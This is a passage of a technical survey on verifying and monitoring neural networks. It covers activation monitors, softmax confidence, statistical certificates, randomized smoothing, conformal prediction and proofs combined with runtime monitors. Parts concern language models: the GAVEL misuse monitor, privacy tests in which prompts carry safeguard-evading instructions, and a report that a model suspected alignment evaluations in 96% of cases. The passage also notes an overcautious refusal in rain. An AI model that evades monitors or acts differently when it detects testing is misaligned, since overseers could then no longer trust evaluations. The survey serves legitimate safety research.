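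"Provably robust" means that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input that differs from some training input by at most Δ in every coordinate. Engineers can instead apply this limit to the values in an inner layer. The theorem does not guarantee that the network's label stays the same within the limit. For example, suppose (0.3, 0) is a training input for the three-neuron network and Δ is 0.1. The sums for h1 and h2 then stay between 0.1 and 0.5, but the sum for h3 ranges from −0.05 to 0.15, so the monitor stores (on, on, either). It must therefore accept (0.2, 0), even though the network assigns class A to (0.3, 0) and class B to (0.2, 0).

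The network on the race track used camera images to predict points for a vehicle to follow. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms for 0.62% of the images taken under normal conditions, and the robust version for 0.125%. At ten images per second, that is a false alarm every 16 seconds on average for the ordinary monitor and every 80 seconds for the robust one. Even the lower rate would be a problem if each alarm made a car brake. Cheng reports that the robust monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one, but gives no detection rate. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised any alarm.

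### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A monitor doesn't have the right answer, so it has to rely on indirect signs of a mistake. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), lists several. A second sensor may disagree with the network, an object may appear to break the laws of motion, or a label may change from one video frame to the next. Unusual activations are another sign.

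Unusual activations suggest that an input is unfamiliar, but the network can still label it correctly. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) mentions a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for trucks. If this network labels an image from a traffic-sign dataset "truck", it may be right.

A familiar input can also get the wrong label. In the MNIST test of stored patterns, every image was an ordinary handwritten digit, and the network still misclassified about 12 in 1,000. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed all of these errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues made this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). Following their suggestion, Azeem and colleagues say that monitors should also detect wrong predictions.

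Tests with new classes don't separate unfamiliar inputs from mistakes. A network that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 mislabels every 7, so a monitor that flags a 7 as unfamiliar also catches a mistake. Henzinger and colleagues also count a mislabeled familiar digit as a successful detection if its values lie outside the boxes. A high detection rate for new classes therefore doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes a monitor would catch.

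### Comparisons with softmax confidence

A much simpler monitor uses only the class scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. People often read the largest number as the network's confidence, and the monitor can reject any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold.

Networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike those they were trained on. In the tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognizes digits, and it assigned a confidence above 95% to about 4,000 of them. Henzinger and colleagues likewise found that confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 performed poorly when the network had learned only a few classes.

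Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing the confidence makes the confidence more useful. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 98%, but dividing them all by 3 first lowers it to 69%. With this adjustment and a threshold of 60%, the digit network in the tutorial rejected a large share of the clothing pictures and still worked well on digits. A fair test of an activation monitor should therefore include both the adjusted and the raw confidence.

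Azeem and colleagues compared 19 monitors on a small MNIST network. The table shows how four of them performed on five kinds of unfamiliar image. Each figure is the percentage chance that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | MDS | Gaussian monitor | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
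| Digits with added noise | 61 | 62 | 48 | 89 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 46 | 64 | 44 | 20 |
| Digits with inverted colors | 56 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated digits | 62 | 69 | 43 | 79 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 98 | 16 | 84 |

MDS measures how far the neurons' values are from those typical of a class, accounting for which neurons usually vary together. It beat softmax confidence in all five rows, though only narrowly for noise. The Gaussian monitor checks whether each neuron's value lies in a range around its average, so it is the most similar of the four to a box monitor. It did worse than softmax confidence every time. GradNorm, which uses gradients, was the best of all 19 monitors on noise and among the worst on inverted colors.

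The scores of 0 may come from a reversed sign in the software rather than a weak method, because a monitor that scores 0 separates the two kinds of image perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. The Gaussian monitor scores below 50 in every row, which would fit this explanation.

The comparison has no figures for the other designs in this section. Azeem and colleagues left out the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary, and their collection does not include the monitor that stores patterns. According to the tutorial, a 2023 detector by Olber and colleagues that also uses on-off patterns outperformed other methods. Activation monitors can therefore be better than softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar images, but the best method and its advantage can change with the kind of image. None of the five rows measures ordinary mistakes.

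### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

How much a monitor improves safety also depends on what the system does after an alarm. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centerline of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading relative to it. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

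Păsăreanu and colleagues used the Prophecy tool to find activations typical of TaxiNet's mistakes. They counted an estimate as a mistake if it was off by more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. The tool used 5,554 images with known positions to learn rules about the values of neurons in the last three layers before the output. One rule, which sets eight conditions on seven neurons, matched 755 of the images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. The runtime guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected rules, so it checks for signs of known mistakes, not for anything new.

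The guard rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 17.9%. For the analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the estimates into five positions and three headings.

| | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in distance | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average error in heading | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Correct position class | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading class | 69.99% | 76% |

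In the published counts, the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings (34%) and 840 of the 7,775 correct ones (11%), although the distance estimate may have been wrong for some of those 840. These counts cover 11,108 images, exactly twice the number used to learn the rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the smaller set separate, but if it was part of the larger one, these figures are too favorable.

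Formally analyzing the camera, the network and every possible view of a taxiway would be infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each true state. For example, if the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet classifies the heading as straight with probability 67.5%, left with 30.4% and right with 2.1%. The program PRISM then computes the probability that a series of estimates leads to a failure.

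If the aircraft starts on the centerline heading straight, the controller without the guard has a 27% chance of steering right, mostly because TaxiNet mistakes "straight" for "left". The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing away from it. If the controller steers right again (4%), the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle. If it steers straight ahead (20%), the aircraft drifts farther right, and steering straight ahead once more takes it off the taxiway.

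Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities and print the code of their models. The models give the following results for the first three steering actions.

| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The guard reduces both probabilities by more than half. They are still far too high for a real aircraft, but the model is so coarse that the comparison between columns is more informative than the absolute values.

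When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the probability of an abort on the order of one in a million. Their model gives a smaller probability for each estimate the system needs, 0.179^10, or about one in 30 million. But this calculation treats the ten images as independent. If glare on the camera causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, so aborts could be far more common. TaxiNet's mistakes may also persist from one image to the next, which would make the failure probabilities in the table too low.

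### Monitors for language models

For a chatbot, the usual concern is harmful behavior rather than a wrong label. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built GAVEL, an activation monitor that raises alarms according to readable rules. They defined 23 elements of behavior, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. For each element, they collected a few hundred short texts and prompted the language model to think about the element while revising each text. They recorded the outputs of the model's attention layers and trained a small network to recognize the elements from them. During a conversation, GAVEL tracks which elements have appeared and checks them against the rules. The rule for tax scams, for example, requires both a threat and the topic of taxation.

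Rozenfeld and colleagues tested how well GAVEL detected nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they used 100 conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. They compared GAVEL with a classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse, two earlier activation monitors, CAST (2024) and JBShield (2025), and Llama Guard 4, which reads only the text. The detection rates below are calculated from the published averages and may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

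| Monitor | Misuse detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 92% | under 1% |
| Activation classifier | 91% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 89% | 3% |
| CAST | 78% | 60% |
| JBShield | 27% | 1% |

The rules seem to reduce false alarms more than they improve detection. For phishing, the activation classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations, while GAVEL flagged almost none. However, the test favors GAVEL because its rules were written for exactly these nine kinds of misuse. GPT-4.1 also generated both the texts used to build GAVEL and the test conversations.

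When Rozenfeld and colleagues told GPT-4 exactly what to look for in the text, it matched the activation monitor GAVEL on straightforward cases. GAVEL did better when the misuse was subtle. In conversations where a chatbot mixed self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of the cases and GPT-4 detected 24%. GAVEL also adds much less overhead than running a second language model, increasing the time Mistral-7B takes per token by less than 1%. It is still unclear how well GAVEL resists people who deliberately try to avoid triggering its rules.

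GAVEL's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations depended heavily on their source. It was 8.8% for UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% for a second collection, DialogueSum. Both rates matter because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse and GAVEL detected 92% of these cases, it would raise 92 correct alarms per 100,000 conversations. At the higher rate, it would also raise about 8,800 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to read about 96 harmless conversations for every case of misuse it caught. At the lower rate, the reviewer would have to read about nine.

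## Probability guarantees from random samples

The error rates of monitors describe particular test sets. If testers draw inputs at random from the situations a network will operate in, they can also bound its failure rate on untested inputs. This bound is called a statistical certificate. It is weaker than a proof, but testers only need to run the network to obtain it. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the network's size, so the method works for networks that no verifier can handle.

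### When every sample passes

Suppose that a network fails on a share p of all inputs. A random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n do pass, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, which gives

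p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent random samples all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. 3,000 passes therefore give a bound of about 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion passes. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n. If one of the n samples fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. At 95% confidence, a network whose failure rate is above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, if the testers count every attempt. If a company tests 20 networks that each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, using 3,000 samples per network, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. For the same reason, a team that repairs a network after a failure needs fresh samples.

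In the three-neuron network, the pattern (on, on, either) does not guarantee class A. The inputs that follow it form a triangle with an area of 1, and those with x1 at most 0.25, which get class B, form a smaller triangle with an area of 0.0625. If all inputs are equally likely, 6.25% of those that follow the pattern get class B. Three random inputs that follow the pattern would all get class A with probability 0.9375^3, or 82%, so a three-sample test would usually miss the problem. With a hundred samples, that probability falls to 0.16%. The proved pattern (either, either, on) would certainly pass the hundred-sample test, but the bound on its failure rate would still be 3%, because sampling can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very small one.

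The formula doesn't apply to the VGG-19 experiment, because the attacked images were neither random nor independent.

Other questions need more samples, and *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox that calculates how many. In one example, a small network outputs a point in the plane, which must lie within 20,000 of the origin for at least 99.9% of inputs. At 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure bound would need 6,905 samples. One of the toolbox's methods uses 12,510 because it also adjusts the limit of 20,000 to fit the samples. Another estimates the whole distribution of distances to within 0.1 percentage points and needs 3.8 million. Ruling out a failure rate of ε takes about 1/ε samples, while measuring a rate to within ε takes about 1/ε².

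The larger sample produced a much tighter limit, 767 instead of 16,221. But because the estimate can be off by 0.1 points, the tighter limit is guaranteed at the stated confidence for only 99.8% of inputs. Both methods require the user to supply the distribution of inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

Random tests inside a perturbation ball can't exclude a rare counterexample. Randomized smoothing uses random samples to give a guarantee that covers every input in the ball. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defense. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it, meaning that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about the network. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the original network and returns the most common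 label. The result is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and distances are Euclidean.

If the input moves a little, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap, so a large majority can't disappear at once. How far the input can move before the majority label might change depends on p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, A. For a given p and a move of distance d, the worst-case network gives other labels where the move increases the probability of noisy copies by the largest factor. Cohen and colleagues show that this network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move.

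Only the noise in the direction of the move then matters. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary is at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input, because a share p of the noise falls short of it. After the move, the probability of label A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is above one half, so A keeps its majority, as long as

d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

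If p is 90% and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the worst-case network with the same p would change its majority label just beyond it.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues guess the majority label from 100 noisy copies, then test the guess on 100,000 fresh ones. If all 100,000 agree, then by the zero-failure bound, p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if every copy agrees, it is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 2.17 with a million.

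Unlike the zero-failure bound, this certificate doesn't depend on how likely each input is in practice, because the only samples are of noise that the certifier draws. Within the radius, the label holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen with full knowledge of the network. There is still a 0.1% chance that the noise was misleading, so among 50,000 certified images, up to 50 certificates may be invalid on average.

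The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if an engineer deploys the original network. The two can classify the same input differently. The three-neuron network assigns class B to (0.2, 0), but with σ = 0.5 it assigns class A to about 60% of the noisy copies of this input, because class B occupies a narrow region there. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs A, with a certified radius of about 0.12.

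The majority vote also has to run for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photograph for a vote among 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An attacker can make abstentions more common by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied.

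### Results on photographs

Smoothing works on ImageNet, where ordinary robustness proofs are infeasible for most networks. The best smoothed classifiers have improved a great deal since 2019. Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image the same way (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification, and trained the classifier on examples where the noise removal goes badly wrong (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). The table shows certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

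| Work | Test images | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The 64% in the last row comes from only 100 images, so the figure for ImageNet as a whole could be anywhere from about 54% to 73%. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses different amounts of noise in different parts of the image and reports 58% at radius 1.0, 50% at 2.0 and 43% at 3.0.

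These radii are small for photographs. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 80 brightness levels in ten pixels or 8 levels in a thousand. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by one level produces a distance of 1.52, which exceeds that radius.

The rows also combine classifiers with different noise levels, because no single level works well at every radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for one model at two levels. With σ = 0.5, the model certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1.0 but none at 2.0, because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.60. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 24.0% at radius 2.0, but its accuracy without any attack falls from 74.4% to 56.0%.

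Sun and colleagues therefore let a second network choose the noise level for each image. They prove that the guarantee still holds if this choice is constant throughout the ball around the image, which they certify by smoothing the second network as well. The chances of error from the two certifications add up. After further training, their system certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. The system is a compromise, since one of the fixed noise levels does better at each radius.

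A low certified accuracy can also come from a loose theorem. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares Gaussian smoothing with certificates based on differential privacy, a theory about how much one change to the data can affect a random result. Both classifiers were about 81% accurate on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.05, smoothing certified 75.75% of the images and the differential privacy method certified 51.65%.

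Computing time is the main practical obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the 2019 procedure takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lei and colleagues report 1 minute and 41 seconds per image for their best model, compared with 52 minutes for the slowest earlier method they tested.

### Conformal prediction

Smoothing certifies that a label is stable. Conformal prediction addresses correctness instead, but it guarantees only that the set of labels it returns contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

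Split conformal prediction needs calibration examples, which are labeled inputs that were not used in training. Engineers compute a misfit for each one, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in the right label. Suppose they have 99 examples and sort the misfits from low to high. For a new input, the system returns every label whose misfit is at or below the 90th calibration misfit. If the input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the misfit of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the returned set contains the right label.

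This argument assumes nothing about the network. A poor network gets the same guarantee as a good one but has to return larger sets.

The 90% is an average over inputs, so it gives little information about any one of them. If nine in ten photographs are easy, and the network's set always contains the right label for those but never for the hard ones, the average is still 90%. The 90% also need not hold among sets with only one label. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets list every label and the other 500 list one label each, of which 100 are wrong. Then 90% of all the sets contain the right label, but only 80% of the single-label sets do.

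Engineers can calibrate separately for known groups, such as daytime and nighttime images, if they have enough examples of each. They can't do this for individual inputs. Statisticians have proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees 90% for practically every input must return sets too large to be useful.

### Mapping safe regions

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, presents ε-ProVe, which uses random samples to find which regions of a network's input space are safe or unsafe, something a failure rate doesn't show. ε-ProVe tests 3,500 random points in a box of inputs. It labels the box safe if all the points satisfy the property and unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

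If 1,379 random samples from a single box all pass, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the box is unsafe. But a map may contain thousands of boxes, and the confidence should hold for all of them together. For 10,000 boxes, this takes about 3,200 samples per box, so Marzari and colleagues use 3,500. The number of samples needed per box grows slowly with the number of boxes because each extra sample makes a misleading result less likely by a constant factor.

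On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labeled 78.50% of the input space safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method found 79.1% but took almost four hours. For the second aircraft property, which involves a distant and much slower intruder, ε-ProVe produced 2,462 safe boxes for one network in 27 seconds. The boxes cover 97.47% of the specified inputs, compared with a safe share of 99.25% estimated from a million random samples. For another aircraft network, ε-ProVe labeled the entire input set safe, and a verifier confirmed that there were no counterexamples.

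Without that confirmation, "safe" means that up to 0.5% of each box may violate the property. This matters if someone is looking for violations. In the three-neuron network, class B occupies 0.05% of the ball of radius 0.3505 around (0.6, 0). There is a 17% chance that 3,500 random points all miss this region, in which case ε-ProVe would label the box safe. The label would be valid under ε-ProVe's definition, but the gradient search described earlier reaches the region in four steps.

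### Certificates for language models

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply the same statistics to language models. They argue that some prompt will always make such a model fail, so it is more useful to measure how often it fails on a specified distribution of prompts. Lumos is a programming language for defining that distribution. The user describes the possible elements of a prompt as a network of linked concepts. Lumos draws random combinations of these elements, turns them into independent prompts, and passes the model's responses to a judge. It then uses the number of acceptable responses to calculate an interval for the true rate of acceptable responses.

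In one test, two models that accept images answered questions about simulated driving scenes, with 200 samples per scenario and 95% confidence. When asked whether the car could turn right, which it always could, Qwen2-VL was correct 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, but in the example they show, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. The other model, Llava, had a more worrying result. In clear weather, it was right about whether the car had to stop only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one case it described the road as clear although a barrier stood in the way.

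The second test concerned private email addresses. Each prompt combined a request for an address with a random mixture of instructions meant to overcome the model's safeguards. Chaudhary and colleagues first sampled one response per prompt under the models' default settings. The interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94% to 99% for both models. They then used another tool, Beaver, which considers everything the model could generate and bounds the total probability of the responses that would reveal private data. With Beaver, the average interval for Qwen-3 was only 52% to 76%. A certificate for a language model therefore needs to specify how the system chooses its responses, as well as the prompts and the judge.

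### When use differs from testing

All these guarantees except smoothing assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Suppose testers of the pattern (on, on, either) collect only followers with x1 above 0.5. Every sample gets class A, and after 3,000 samples the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which is correct for the distribution they sampled. If the system later receives followers with x1 below 0.25, it fails on all of them.

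If a distribution shift makes no input more than ten times as likely as it was during testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, for example from 0.1% to 1%. But engineers rarely know such a limit, and attackers don't have to stay within one.

Samples that depend on each other also weaken the bound. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, all from the same street in the same weather. Those images may provide no more information about another city than a few independent photographs would.

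### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand systems running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such rates.

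Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If nothing is known beforehand about a program's failure rate and the program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. Their calculation treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. Someone with good reasons from outside the test to expect a low rate could be more confident.

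Both papers were about conventional software, for which testing means hours of operation. A small neural network can process billions of inputs quickly, so testing it on 3 billion samples is feasible when a computer can check the property, such as never advising "clear of conflict" in a given situation. The difficulty is then generating the inputs, because a simulator has to reproduce the real distribution so well that even one-in-a-billion events occur about as often as they should. For photographs, someone would also have to correctly label 3 billion of them.

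Looser targets are easier to test but may not be good enough for a widely used system. A chatbot with a certified failure rate below 1 in 1,000 could still fail in up to 1,000 of every million conversations.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model may detect that a prompt comes from a test and respond differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This finding doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But if such suspicion does change a model's behavior, test results mostly describe how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested.

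Suppose that a model passes 3,000 tests but writes in 96% of them that it may be in a test, which it rarely does in real conversations. Only 120 of the tests then resemble real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Even 2.5% may be too low, because a model can detect a test without writing that it has.

When a model behaves differently because it detects a test, that is another distribution shift, since the model can only react to differences between test prompts and real ones. Testers can reduce those differences by drawing prompts at random from real conversations. But the situations that worry them most may hardly ever occur there, and prompts that testers write to create those situations may again contain signs of a test.

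## Combining proofs, monitors and tests

A statistical certificate assumes that the inputs in deployment resemble the test inputs, and usually nobody can check this for an individual input. A proof can also rest on an assumption, but if that assumption is about the network's activations, a monitor can check it for every input, and the proof then covers each input that passes.

### Proofs that depend on a monitor

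Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, combined a proof with a monitor in four steps:

1. Engineers choose a layer near the output and draw a box around the values that the training images produce there, as for the box monitors described earlier.
2. A verifier proves that every combination of values in the box leads to a safe output.
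3. In use, a monitor checks whether the new image's values lie in the box.
4. If they do, the output is safe. If they don't, the monitor raises an alarm.

The conclusion in step 4 holds for every input that passes, even one that an attacker designed, because the proof covers the whole box. We need observation only to judge how useful the box is. If images in use often fall outside the box, the system raises more alarms, but the outputs it accepts are still safe.

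Suppose that class A is the safe output of the three-neuron network and that the training inputs are (0.4, −0.2), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0). On these inputs, h1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, h2 from 0.3 to 0.8 and h3 from 0.15 to 0.55. The lowest possible score in the box formed by these ranges is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.15, so every input whose neuron values lie in the box gets class A. The monitor accepts (0.6, 0) and raises an alarm for (0.1, 0), which gets class B. It also raises an alarm for (0, 1), although that input gets class A.

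Engineers can widen the box a little to reduce false alarms, as Cheng and colleagues suggest in their tutorial on monitoring, but a wider box is harder to prove safe. Here, widening each range by 0.05 at both ends lowers the worst score to zero, and the proof fails.

The verifier has to analyze only the layers after the box, so it can ignore the millions of pixels and the early layers. The verifier could instead compute a box that contains the layer's values for every possible image, which would make the monitor unnecessary. But the possible images include random noise and images without any texture, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues say that verification then always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic.

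A proved activation pattern works in the same way, with a pattern in place of the box, while an unproved one lacks step 2.

### Describing what an image shows

For a self-driving car, whether an output is safe depends on the scene. Steering left is dangerous if the road bends right, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore train a small second network to detect such bends from the values in the monitored layer. The verifier then searches the box for values that this detector classifies as a right-hand bend and that make the main network steer left.

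| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| No values in the box combine "bends right" from the detector with steering left | Proof |
| This image's values lie in the box | Monitor, for each image |
| The detector recognizes right-hand bends | Tests on labeled images |
| Most images in use pass the monitor | Tests on recorded drives |

If the detector misses a bend, the proof doesn't apply to that image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it, and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. If 20% of images show right-hand bends and the detector misses 1% of those, γ is 0.2%. Engineers can only estimate γ from labeled samples, so the guarantee about real bends is statistical even though the verifier produces a proof.

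### The Audi network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied the method to an Audi network that uses camera images to compute the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network backs up a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 highway, in varying weather and from different lanes.

The researchers proved that, if the monitor accepts the image, the network never suggests steering far to the left when the detector reports a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. The proof rules out only a gross error, and driving straight on in a bend can also take a car off the road.

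A simple box was often too loose for a proof, because it doesn't capture how neurons vary together. The researchers therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighboring neurons, which the monitor can check just as quickly.

The method failed for some scenes. A detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network discards information it doesn't need before the last layers. Without a working detector, nobody can state the property or prove it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues do not report γ or how often the monitor raised an alarm, so their work shows the construction is possible on a real driving network but not how well it would perform on the road.

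### What happens after an alarm

After an alarm, the proof doesn't cover the network's output, which may be right or wrong, so the system needs a fallback. A car might hand control to another system or slow down and stop. The Audi network is itself a backup, so if the main system has already failed, the car needs a third option.

The fallback also has to act in time. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that processes ten images per second and brakes only when the monitor detects an error. At 30 meters per second, the car travels 15 meters during a half-second delay.

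An unsafe action can occur only if the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback fails, or if the monitor accepts an image in which the detector has missed the bend. Suppose the monitor rejects 1% of images and the fallback fails in one of 1,000 such cases. That adds at most 0.001% to the probability of an unsafe action, while a γ of 0.2% can add 200 times as much. Improving the detector would then increase safety more than strengthening the proof or improving the fallback.

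*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a collision-avoidance demonstration for aircraft with a fallback of this kind. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A separate monitor predicts where both aircraft will fly and switches to the backup if the network's route looks unsafe. One test scenario used a deliberately defective network. The monitor checks the proposed route rather than the network's activations, so it works with any network, but it relies on correctly predicting the other aircraft's path.

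### Verification during operation

In the Audi example, the verifier finishes before the car drives. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead runs the verifier while the system operates, and only on the states the system could soon reach.

One way to prove a system safe is to check a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, such as a satellite's position and velocity. The number must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Where it equals zero, the system's motion must never make it fall. If all three conditions hold, the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. Researchers often train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as the barrier function, but it proves nothing until a verifier has confirmed the conditions.

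Checking them everywhere takes far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. With a grid of 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional system has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs only about a hundred. The exact future path is unknown, but over a short period the possible paths stay close together.

At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen number of steps. This requires a model of the system's motion and limits on the controller's commands, but no access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero, and finds the barrier network's activation pattern there. The network is linear across states that share a pattern, so the conditions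 are easy to check. The monitor then checks patterns that differ in one neuron, and continues until it has covered the part of the boundary inside the region. If a condition fails, it triggers the fallback.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying in a permitted zone. The controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds. The table compares full verification in advance with monitoring 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. Where the table gives two times, the lower is for runs without a violation and the higher for runs with one.

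| Barrier network | Full verification | Average time per step | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 4.1 ms | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | Proved in 253 s | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0 or 7.8 ms | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | Violated, found in 6 s | 4.4 or 8.9 ms | 181 |

There were 323 runs for each network, although the published counts for the third add up to only 306. For that network, the full verifier could not determine whether the barrier function was valid, but the monitor showed that it was not, since a single violation is enough to invalidate it.

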